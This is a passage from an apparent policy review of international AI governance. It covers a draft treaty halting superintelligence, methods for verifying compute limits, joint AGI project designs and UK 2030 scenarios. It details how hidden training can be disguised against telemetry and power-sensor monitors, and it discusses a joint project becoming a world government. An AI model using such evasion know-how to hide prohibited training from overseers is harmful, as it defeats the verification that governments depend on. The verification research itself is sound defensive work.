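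Coe and Vaynman partly avoid the problem by including negotiations that produced no agreement. Their cases cover arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. But great-power rivalries were so expensive partly because nobody had managed to limit them, so inspections may be less of an obstacle in other rivalries. An analysis in War on the Rocks looked beyond American and Russian treaties and found that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can even help rivals agree, according to the New Books Network.

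The Baruch Plan is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They therefore put less weight on the failure itself than on how the people involved formed their beliefs. American officials badly underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and that error made them less willing to give up their own. Governments confident of a long lead in AI could make the same mistake.

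## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence and the means to verify it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the fullest text of an AI treaty so far. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and borrows many clauses from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until that changes, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing AI.

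### Who would decide

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any state could join. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would keep a register of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the technical limits. Its director-general could tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, but these changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

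Other states might join the council later, but they would have no right to a seat. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and its disputed status would complicate membership. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is not a party to that treaty, but it admits inspectors and considers itself bound by the rules.

### Limits on training, chips and research

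Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model performs well. The draft measures the size of a training run in floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips perform. It sets these limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros).
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
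- Runs below 10²² operations need no approval.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.

The upper limit is low compared with the computation already used to train existing models. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous model.

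For a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to agree to the run in writing before it began. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The draft also covers any connected group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities that are open to inspection. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cluster small enough to escape registration would be impractical for a banned run. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and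 use them remotely.

Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making the chips. States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from members. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, improves AI chips, or develops ways to train models outside monitored sites.

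### Violations, withdrawal and the path to adoption

A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But inspections would require consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services to check the other.

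If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage an illegal project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and states that had never joined could also be targets. This would give members a legal right to carry out the kind of sabotage threatened under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The draft requires such attacks to be proportionate and open to review, but a nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might retaliate anyway.

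Before leaving, a state would have to give 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke proposes, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues found no earlier arms treaty that requires as much of a departing member.

They sketch one possible path to adoption, in six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
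2. The two governments set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on safety, unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence under the safeguards developed during the halt.

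The first two stages would demand little and could reduce misunderstandings even if the later stages never followed. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is yet worried enough to agree to a halt. They also concede that their plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and that it would hurt companies and financial markets, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

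### Three tasks for inspectors

The draft can work only if each side can tell whether the other is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the verification measures in eight proposals, including this one. A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work. They divide the problem into three tasks:

- Prevent uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes to a monitored facility.
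- Find hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that their owners have not declared.
- Prevent escape from control, so that nobody uses monitored chips for prohibited work.

Most of the proposals focus on preventing escape. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the search for hidden capacity will fail first, as dangerous AI comes to need fewer chips. They assess only what is technically possible, so legal or political obstacles could stop inspectors sooner.

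### Keeping track of new chips

So few companies can make advanced chips that states could monitor all the important factories, or close them if monitoring failed. Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls.

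| Method | How established it is | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping and sales documents | Relatively established | Low | Low |
| Inspecting sites in person | Established | High | High |
| Inspecting sites by remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Moderate, mainly during set-up |
| Asking owners to return random chips at short notice | New | High | Moderate |
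| Timing a chip's replies to trusted servers | New | High | Low |

The last method relies on no signal travelling faster than light. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be in Beijing. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in a bill before the US Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could track chips. Nvidia, a member of the association, has not confirmed his account.

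Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, a scheme that allegedly included deception during an on-site inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to verify the identities of the staff they meet and check that the equipment works.

Their ratings may be too optimistic for a treaty, because a government running a covert project can order the local authorities to help conceal it, while a smuggler has to avoid them.

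### Finding hidden data centres

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. But its catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of only 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies probably know more than the public.

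Satellites can find the largest sites. In one public test, software that analysed satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, but small data centres should be harder to spot because they can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary buildings, while large ones need distinctive equipment.

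The draft's timetable requires states to find even clusters that satellites would probably miss.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time needed to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for finding it | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
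| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Nothing distinctive, since it fits in a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

Electricity records have a similar limit. A load of 10 megawatts stands out, although factories and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a cluster of 100 H100s. For small clusters, governments would have to rely mainly on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers. The draft also gives inconsistent deadlines for the smallest clusters. Its main text requires states to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility within 120 days, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for the smallest.

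Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At the speed the draft assumes, 100,000 H100s would reach the banned level in under three hours, so a state could break the training limit with a single undetected site. If inspectors control new chips, however, a hidden stock cannot grow, and AI chips typically last only a few years. The danger from undeclared chips would then be greatest just after the treaty took effect.

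### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where chips are, they can have them switched off. It is harder to let owners run finished models (inference) while making sure they do not secretly train new ones. Three research teams have used real hardware to test ways of telling inference from training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects AI training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. These readings do not expose the model or its data. Over 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also recognized most attempts to disguise training, including kinds it had not seen before, but its accuracy on the hardest was about 43 percent. A state could use this method on another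 state's chips only if the hardware prevented the operator from falsifying the readings.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Their improved detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An extra test raised that last figure to at least 98 percent.

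Both teams taught their software to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded permitted work and had the monitor flag anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of recordings, usually within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If the recordings of permitted work are incomplete or an operator has tampered with them, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any warning.

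These early results are good, but Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and a treaty would need the results to hold at a much larger scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate 10,000 chips monitored separately would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. They would also need to know how large each run was, since the draft allows some training and the sensors only detect that training is happening.

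Other devices exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every data cable into and out of a data centre. It would compute a short code, or hash, from the data passing through. Changing the data would change the code, so inspectors could keep only the codes and later ask the operator for the original data behind a random sample. A separate secure facility would check that data without showing it to the inspectors.

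Random sampling makes this practical. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for secret connections. The gateway would make the results of prohibited work hard to take out of the building, but it would not directly stop the work.

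Chips could eventually enforce the rules, for instance by running only with a valid licence. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Until then, their draft relies on inspectors stationed at data centres. Power sensors and hashes could make inspections more acceptable, because they reveal far less than access to a company's code. That matters if Coe and Vaynman are right that states often reject inspections for fear of what inspectors will learn.

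### Why research is harder to verify

Limits on chips would not stop researchers from finding better ways to use them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains that such work leaves few physical traces. He cites a study which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to produce about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is less than half the size of the smallest cluster that owners would have to register under the draft.

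Governments do have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which are useful. Frontier research also depends on perhaps tens of thousands of people, few enough for governments to keep in contact with many of them. Most researchers obey the law, and Scher guesses that making the work a crime would cut it to 1 to 10 percent of its previous level. He calls that estimate speculative.

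The advantage of having few people to watch will disappear if AI does the research. A secret project would then need only chips and a capable model, and models can be copied and are much easier to hide than scientists. Scher therefore considers unknown data centres the hardest problem for research limits as well.

He lists 28 possible measures. Several need little preparation, including interviews, intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and signed statements from employees. There is a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. The US financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures need more development, such as using AI to review a company's code and tell inspectors only about possible violations.

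Inspectors could also check training runs on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory would need a large cluster to benefit fully from its discoveries, and using a monitored cluster would expose those discoveries. These checks would not help if the laboratory had enough hidden chips of its own.

Scher also suggests international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for short-notice inspections that the host country cannot refuse, although no member has used them. The draft treaty's inspections are weaker because the United States and China could veto them.

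### How a fixed limit weakens

The research ban is meant mainly to protect the training limit. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model needs 10²⁴ operations when the treaty takes effect and the trend continues, it would need only about 3.3 × 10²³ a year later.

| Years after the treaty takes effect | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s | What the draft requires |
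|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 2 years | Approval, at the very edge of the ban |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months | Approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks | Approval |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks | Approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days | Approval |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days | Nothing |

After a little over four years, anyone with 16 H100s could train the model legally and without telling anyone. The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but after five years it would have to register any machine with more than about a fifteenth of an H100's computing power, which would include good gaming computers. Finding all these machines would be impossible, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring consumers' computers would be wrong even if it worked.

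If the research ban halved the pace of improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, the limit would last a little over eight years instead of four. A single discovery could still shorten that period considerably. The transformer, the design behind most current models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

The draft has probably already lost some of its safety margin. Scher and colleagues set the limit at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. After another year of progress at the usual rate, developers could train an equally capable model without exceeding that limit. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared ban training only above 10²⁷ operations. That limit would be easier to enforce, but on the same trend it would provide about six fewer years of protection.

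The draft's focus on restricting training is also out of date. Scher and colleagues chose it because existing models did not seem able to do much to advance AI research in August 2025, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models now can. By the same reasoning, a treaty signed today would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues are unsure how difficult that would be, and expect it to become harder as models improve.

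### Other objections

A halt lasting decades would deprive patients, workers and businesses of whatever benefits better AI might have brought. Scher and colleagues reply that existing models would remain available and that research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. This would preserve some of the benefits, but the treaty would stop the improvement of general-purpose models, which have produced many recent advances in science and mathematics. The case for the draft therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is without it. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of extinction justifies a halt. People who consider the risk much smaller, or think a short pause would deal with most of it, could reasonably reject a halt lasting decades.

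The treaty would also expand surveillance. Governments would register chips, question scientists and follow the careers of people who had worked on banned topics. The draft exempts small clusters and limits what inspectors may disclose, and Scher and colleagues note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. But AI methods are part of ordinary software work, whereas nuclear weapons research never had many private uses. Officials would have wide discretion over which research to ban, and Scher warns that without safeguards they could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate science.

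Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian rule but think it is greater without a treaty. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect that only a few people, perhaps one to ten, would control a superintelligence. A treaty, they argue, would prevent that and give societies time to build better institutions. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker if superintelligence is far off, because the new surveillance powers would take effect immediately and might last for decades.

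Citizens of other countries have a further reason to object, because two governments, one of them already authoritarian, would set the rules and could deny chips to any state that refused to join. Scher and colleagues expect most states to accept this for the sake of security and access to AI. Their draft allows the council to add members, but only if the United States and China both agree.

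## Designs for joint projects and international institutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence. Other designs would let states continue development under shared control. Some would create a regulator, some would have states build AGI together or share its benefits, and one would call a meeting to settle questions that no state should decide alone. No such regulator or joint project exists yet, so analysts can check whether a design is coherent and gives states a reason to join, but not how it works in practice.

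### Regulators that set standards and inspect

The usual model for an AI regulator is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to do both for AI. It also proposes a separate Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified that state's rules for developers.

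*Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) would give a United Nations body more power, including a worldwide ban on unauthorized AGI development. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), from the Canadian Centre for International Governance Innovation, would start with a treaty on broad aims. States would then add binding protocols one at a time, beginning with safety.

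| Design | Members | What it would control | What a leading state would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency | States that regulate frontier AI, beginning with American allies | Common standards, inspections and access to chips | Assurance that others are not training dangerous AI in secret |
| International AI Governance Organization | States, with seats for companies and civil society | Licences for large computing facilities, inspections and AGI research | Extra votes and a role in leadership |
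| Framework convention with a safety protocol | A core group at first, eventually every state | Licences for risky AI and a joint laboratory for riskier systems | Protection from other countries' dangerous AI |

Access to chips would be a strong incentive for most states to accept Belfield's agency, but a weak one for the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. China would gain if certification gave it chips that American export controls now deny it.

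Christoph's voting rules are meant to satisfy both large and small states. Each state with advanced AI would have 100 votes, plus more for its technological contributions. Other states would start with 50 or 25, and companies and civil society would share 200. If two states started with 100 votes, 40 with 50 and 150 with 25, the United States would start with 100 of 6,150 votes, or less than 2 percent, so nearly all its influence would depend on the extra votes.

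The rules may also contradict each other. Critical decisions need two-thirds of the votes, but no coalition may exercise more than 40 percent. If states that vote together count as a coalition, no critical decision can pass.

Christoph's ban would also cover much more than AGI. One of its thresholds is a training run of 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10²² operations, and training DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 35 times as many. The organization would need five to seven years to become fully operational. It would turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, to punish a state that refused to comply.

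Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose regulating AI according to its risk to the world. AI with negligible risk would need no common rules, and developers of AI with manageable risk would need a licence. Only an international joint laboratory could build systems with a higher but tolerable risk, and nobody could build anything more dangerous. Politicians would set the limits, perhaps using other industries as a guide. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year.

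Nobody can yet measure the risk from an AI system that precisely. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would rely on the most cautious estimates. Governments that had agreed on the limits could still argue over whether to ban a model if credible estimates of its risk ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

The expert panel that Jerome Glenn chaired for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly made more modest requests. Its members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Lan Xue from China. According to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025), the panel asked for a General Assembly session on AGI, an observatory, a system for certifying safe AGI, and consideration of a UN convention and agency. In the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General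 Intelligence* (2025), Glenn describes the agency proposal as a feasibility study.

An observatory could start work before any state accepted limits, but it would depend on what developers chose to reveal. In September 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI did not recommend an agency but wanted the possibility studied, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

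### A CERN for AI

People who want states to develop AI jointly often call for a "CERN for AI". European governments pooled money to fund CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, because particle accelerators had become too expensive for small countries to build alone. Belfield expects the cost of frontier AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which could give states a similar reason to pool money.

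Even rivals can take part in CERN because its research has little military use. Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable, because frontier AI has obvious military uses and is valuable enough to steal, and instead proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The F-35 fighter programme is a closer model than CERN, since partners' access to technology and contracts depends on what they contribute, though it is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

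Belfield compares an allied project with a private one and a purely American one. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. The cost argument for a joint project is also weaker for AI than it was for particle physics, because a few American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

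### MacAskill's international AGI project

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a more detailed design for a joint project in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organization Forethought. A group of democracies would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. MacAskill tentatively favours the idea over the three main alternatives, but expects many of his details to be wrong.

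| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A project run by the United States alone | No country controls AGI alone, and pooled resources may produce a larger lead | More bureaucracy and more opportunities for leaks |
| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly would reduce racing, and governments could improve security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
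| A project led by the United Nations | Easier to set up, with fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others matter to the chip supply chain. Together they have about 9 percent of the world's population, and MacAskill concedes that the choice is unjust to most of the rest of the world. The proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, in the hope that China might join later.

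The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Members would need its permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. MacAskill also wants the project's own training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, which he accepts because a large lead would let the project slow down or pause at dangerous moments.

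Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent between them, and countries that obey the project's rules 10 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders.

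The founders' consent matters because companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have at least 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could reach two-thirds by itself. The other founders could stop it only by withholding their consent, but the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal omits the requirement for that consent.

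MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be in other founding countries, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt it. The kill switches and encryption would have to withstand tampering by the US government, which would control the sites of half the data centres, and chips secure enough for this are probably still years away.

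### What Intelsat shows

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the organization that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how quickly the organization was set up. The US Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements, and the network covered the world by 1969.

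The United States started with about 60 percent of the votes. Important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 percent, so it needed some European support. For matters such as budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

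The United States promised to renegotiate in return for early control of Intelsat. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40 percent and transferred management from an American company to Intelsat itself. All sides had expected the American technological lead to shrink.

With AGI, the United States' lead might grow instead. MacAskill's treaty would postpone permanent arrangements until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever is sooner. By then, the United States might be too powerful for its partners to force it to give up any votes. Satellites were also easier to share because armed forces kept separate systems for secret communications, but a general-purpose AI that designs medicines could also help design weapons.

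### Who would get the benefits

MacAskill wants countries outside the project to gain enough that they do not steal its models or race against it. Those that refrained from frontier training would get cheap access to the project's AI, promises to respect their sovereignty and, between them, 10 percent of its shares. Half of those shares would be divided equally between countries and half according to population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, a country of 50 million people would receive about $580 million, or less than $12 a person, which would do little for people who had lost their jobs to AGI.

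Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that states negotiate separate protocols on access to AI and on sharing its gains. They argue for making these commitments early, because states are more likely to accept and honour them before anyone has received the gains.

*Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts more emphasis on the gap between rich and poor countries. Yao et al. want the United Nations to be the main forum, and describe China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for developing countries. They aim for "capacity co-building", which means helping those countries develop their own data centres, expertise, local-language models and safety tests.

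Countries that can run AI themselves do not depend on access that a foreign project could withdraw. But if they rely on open models, nobody can recall a dangerous one. They may also become dependent on a different supplier. Yao et al.'s examples include a Malaysian system that uses Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models.

### A convention when progress speeds up

In an intelligence explosion, AI would accelerate technological progress, including progress in AI itself, as dramatically as the industrial revolution did, but perhaps within months or a few years. Forethought proposes that governments define a threshold to mark its start. A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed it, guided by test results, investment and economic data.

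The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month at that point and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the rights, if any, of digital beings. They would also discuss how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. The United States would probably have the final say.

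A one-month pause would use up about a third of a three-month American lead. In return, rivals would have less reason to steal models or attack. The delegates would also know more than today's negotiators and could use better AI.

The panel might not recognize the threshold in time. If governments had defined it as a doubling in the pace of AI progress, a panel with METR's evidence could not have been sure that AI had crossed it, because METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from less than double to well over double. METR also needed eleven weeks inside the company, and published its result about a year after the faster pace began.

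In Gan's model, the second half of full-speed development takes three months. If the panel began an eleven-week investigation at the halfway point, it would finish with about two weeks left, and by then one country might already be too powerful to bargain with. Economic data would take even longer to arrive, since governments publish growth figures weeks after each quarter ends.

The panel could decide faster if it had permanent access to developers' internal data. Governments could also set a lower threshold, at the risk of a false alarm. An unnecessary pause would last only a month, but the United States might refuse to pause again. One reader of Forethought's proposal warned that governments might instead wait for an explosion that never comes while smaller problems accumulate. Forethought accepts that regulating these problems now is a serious alternative, but thinks planning a convention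 would encourage such work.

### Coalitions without the superpowers

Middle powers, which have influence but no leading AI developers, could act before the United States or China agrees. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* outlines a treaty that would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 percent of both world economic output and world population. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both conditions.

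Members of the treaty would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. They would respond to dangerous research with penalties escalating from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases could claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that the superpowers would eventually join, because each could weaken the other by joining first.

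A superpower could instead pressure members one by one. Belfield points out that East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence against China, so they are unlikely to join even a rival development project. The treaty's designers also accept that economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

So far, middle powers have cooperated on a much smaller scale. Under one agreement, reported in October, Canadian researchers and start-ups will be able to use Jupiter, in Germany, and other EU-funded supercomputers (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Even together, Europe and Canada have nothing to match the giant American data centres, according to *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* (Loupia, 2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI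 agency* (2026) recommends the more limited goal of having enough capacity and bargaining power to avoid subordination to either superpower.

### Leaks, delay and drift towards world government

A joint project gives more governments access to secrets, and a spy in any of them could steal a model. Governments may still protect models better than companies do, and one project would have fewer sites to guard than several competing ones. But a monopoly could lose its whole lead in a single theft.

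Delay may be harder to avoid. Intelsat's interim agreements took two years to negotiate, although the United States wanted them quickly and had a large technological lead. If negotiations began now and took as long, they would finish at the end of 2028, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would control how its AI behaved. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm other states and prevent them from building their own. Finke also notes that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single member.

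Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies would be safer than one government, because its members could resist a partner that became authoritarian. But a coalition with most of the chip supply chain and several strong armies would be harder for outsiders to stop, so its internal checks would have to work. But MacAskill's voting rules could let the United States make even major decisions alone. Because of the uncertainty, Forethought proposes making the first arrangements temporary, which helps only if members can still enforce the promise to renegotiate.

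### Why a leading state might refuse

MacAskill gives the United States several reasons to join. Joining would let it share the cost, attract foreign researchers who might refuse to help one country dominate the world, and secure its supply of chips. Its allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. He thinks these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up so little control by joining.

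Careful drafting can remove contradictions from the voting rules and make such incentives explicit, but it cannot make a government want to join. The United States chose to create Intelsat before its allies had put any real pressure on it. The US government wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly that neglected poorer countries.

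MacAskill thinks American leaders would be most likely to accept a joint AGI project if they believed an intelligence explosion was a real possibility. The same belief would also make them more tempted to build AGI alone.

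## Scenarios written for governments and tests of the method

Governments cannot yet know whether the United States would join a shared AGI project, or how capable AI will be by the time anyone has to decide. Some therefore plan with scenarios, which are detailed, internally consistent accounts of possible futures. Officials write several that differ sharply and work out how a policy would fare in each, without having to agree on which future is coming.

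### How the British government made its set

One of the fullest published examples is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five versions of the year 2030 for British policymakers. The office developed its method in 2023, for an earlier set, with the help of more than 70 experts. It had four steps:

1. The office chose five "critical uncertainties", which matter a great deal to the future of AI and are hard to predict: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
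2. It described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each.
3. Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties give 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Mass job losses, for example, are hard to explain in a future where few businesses use AI.
4. Experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, and the office wrote a story about each.

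For the 2026 update, the office kept much the same uncertainties but separated job losses from adoption, bringing the total to six. It scores each from 1 to 5.

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Breadth of access to frontier AI | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
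| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job losses | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028 because compute and good data run short. AI adds little to economic growth. Governments restrict trade in AI supplies and attack each other's computers, but defences are strong enough to prevent serious escalation.
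- **Open Frontier:** AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones, so more people benefit from AI and more people misuse it. The world is largely split between American and Chinese spheres of influence, and conflict in East Asia limits the supply of chips.
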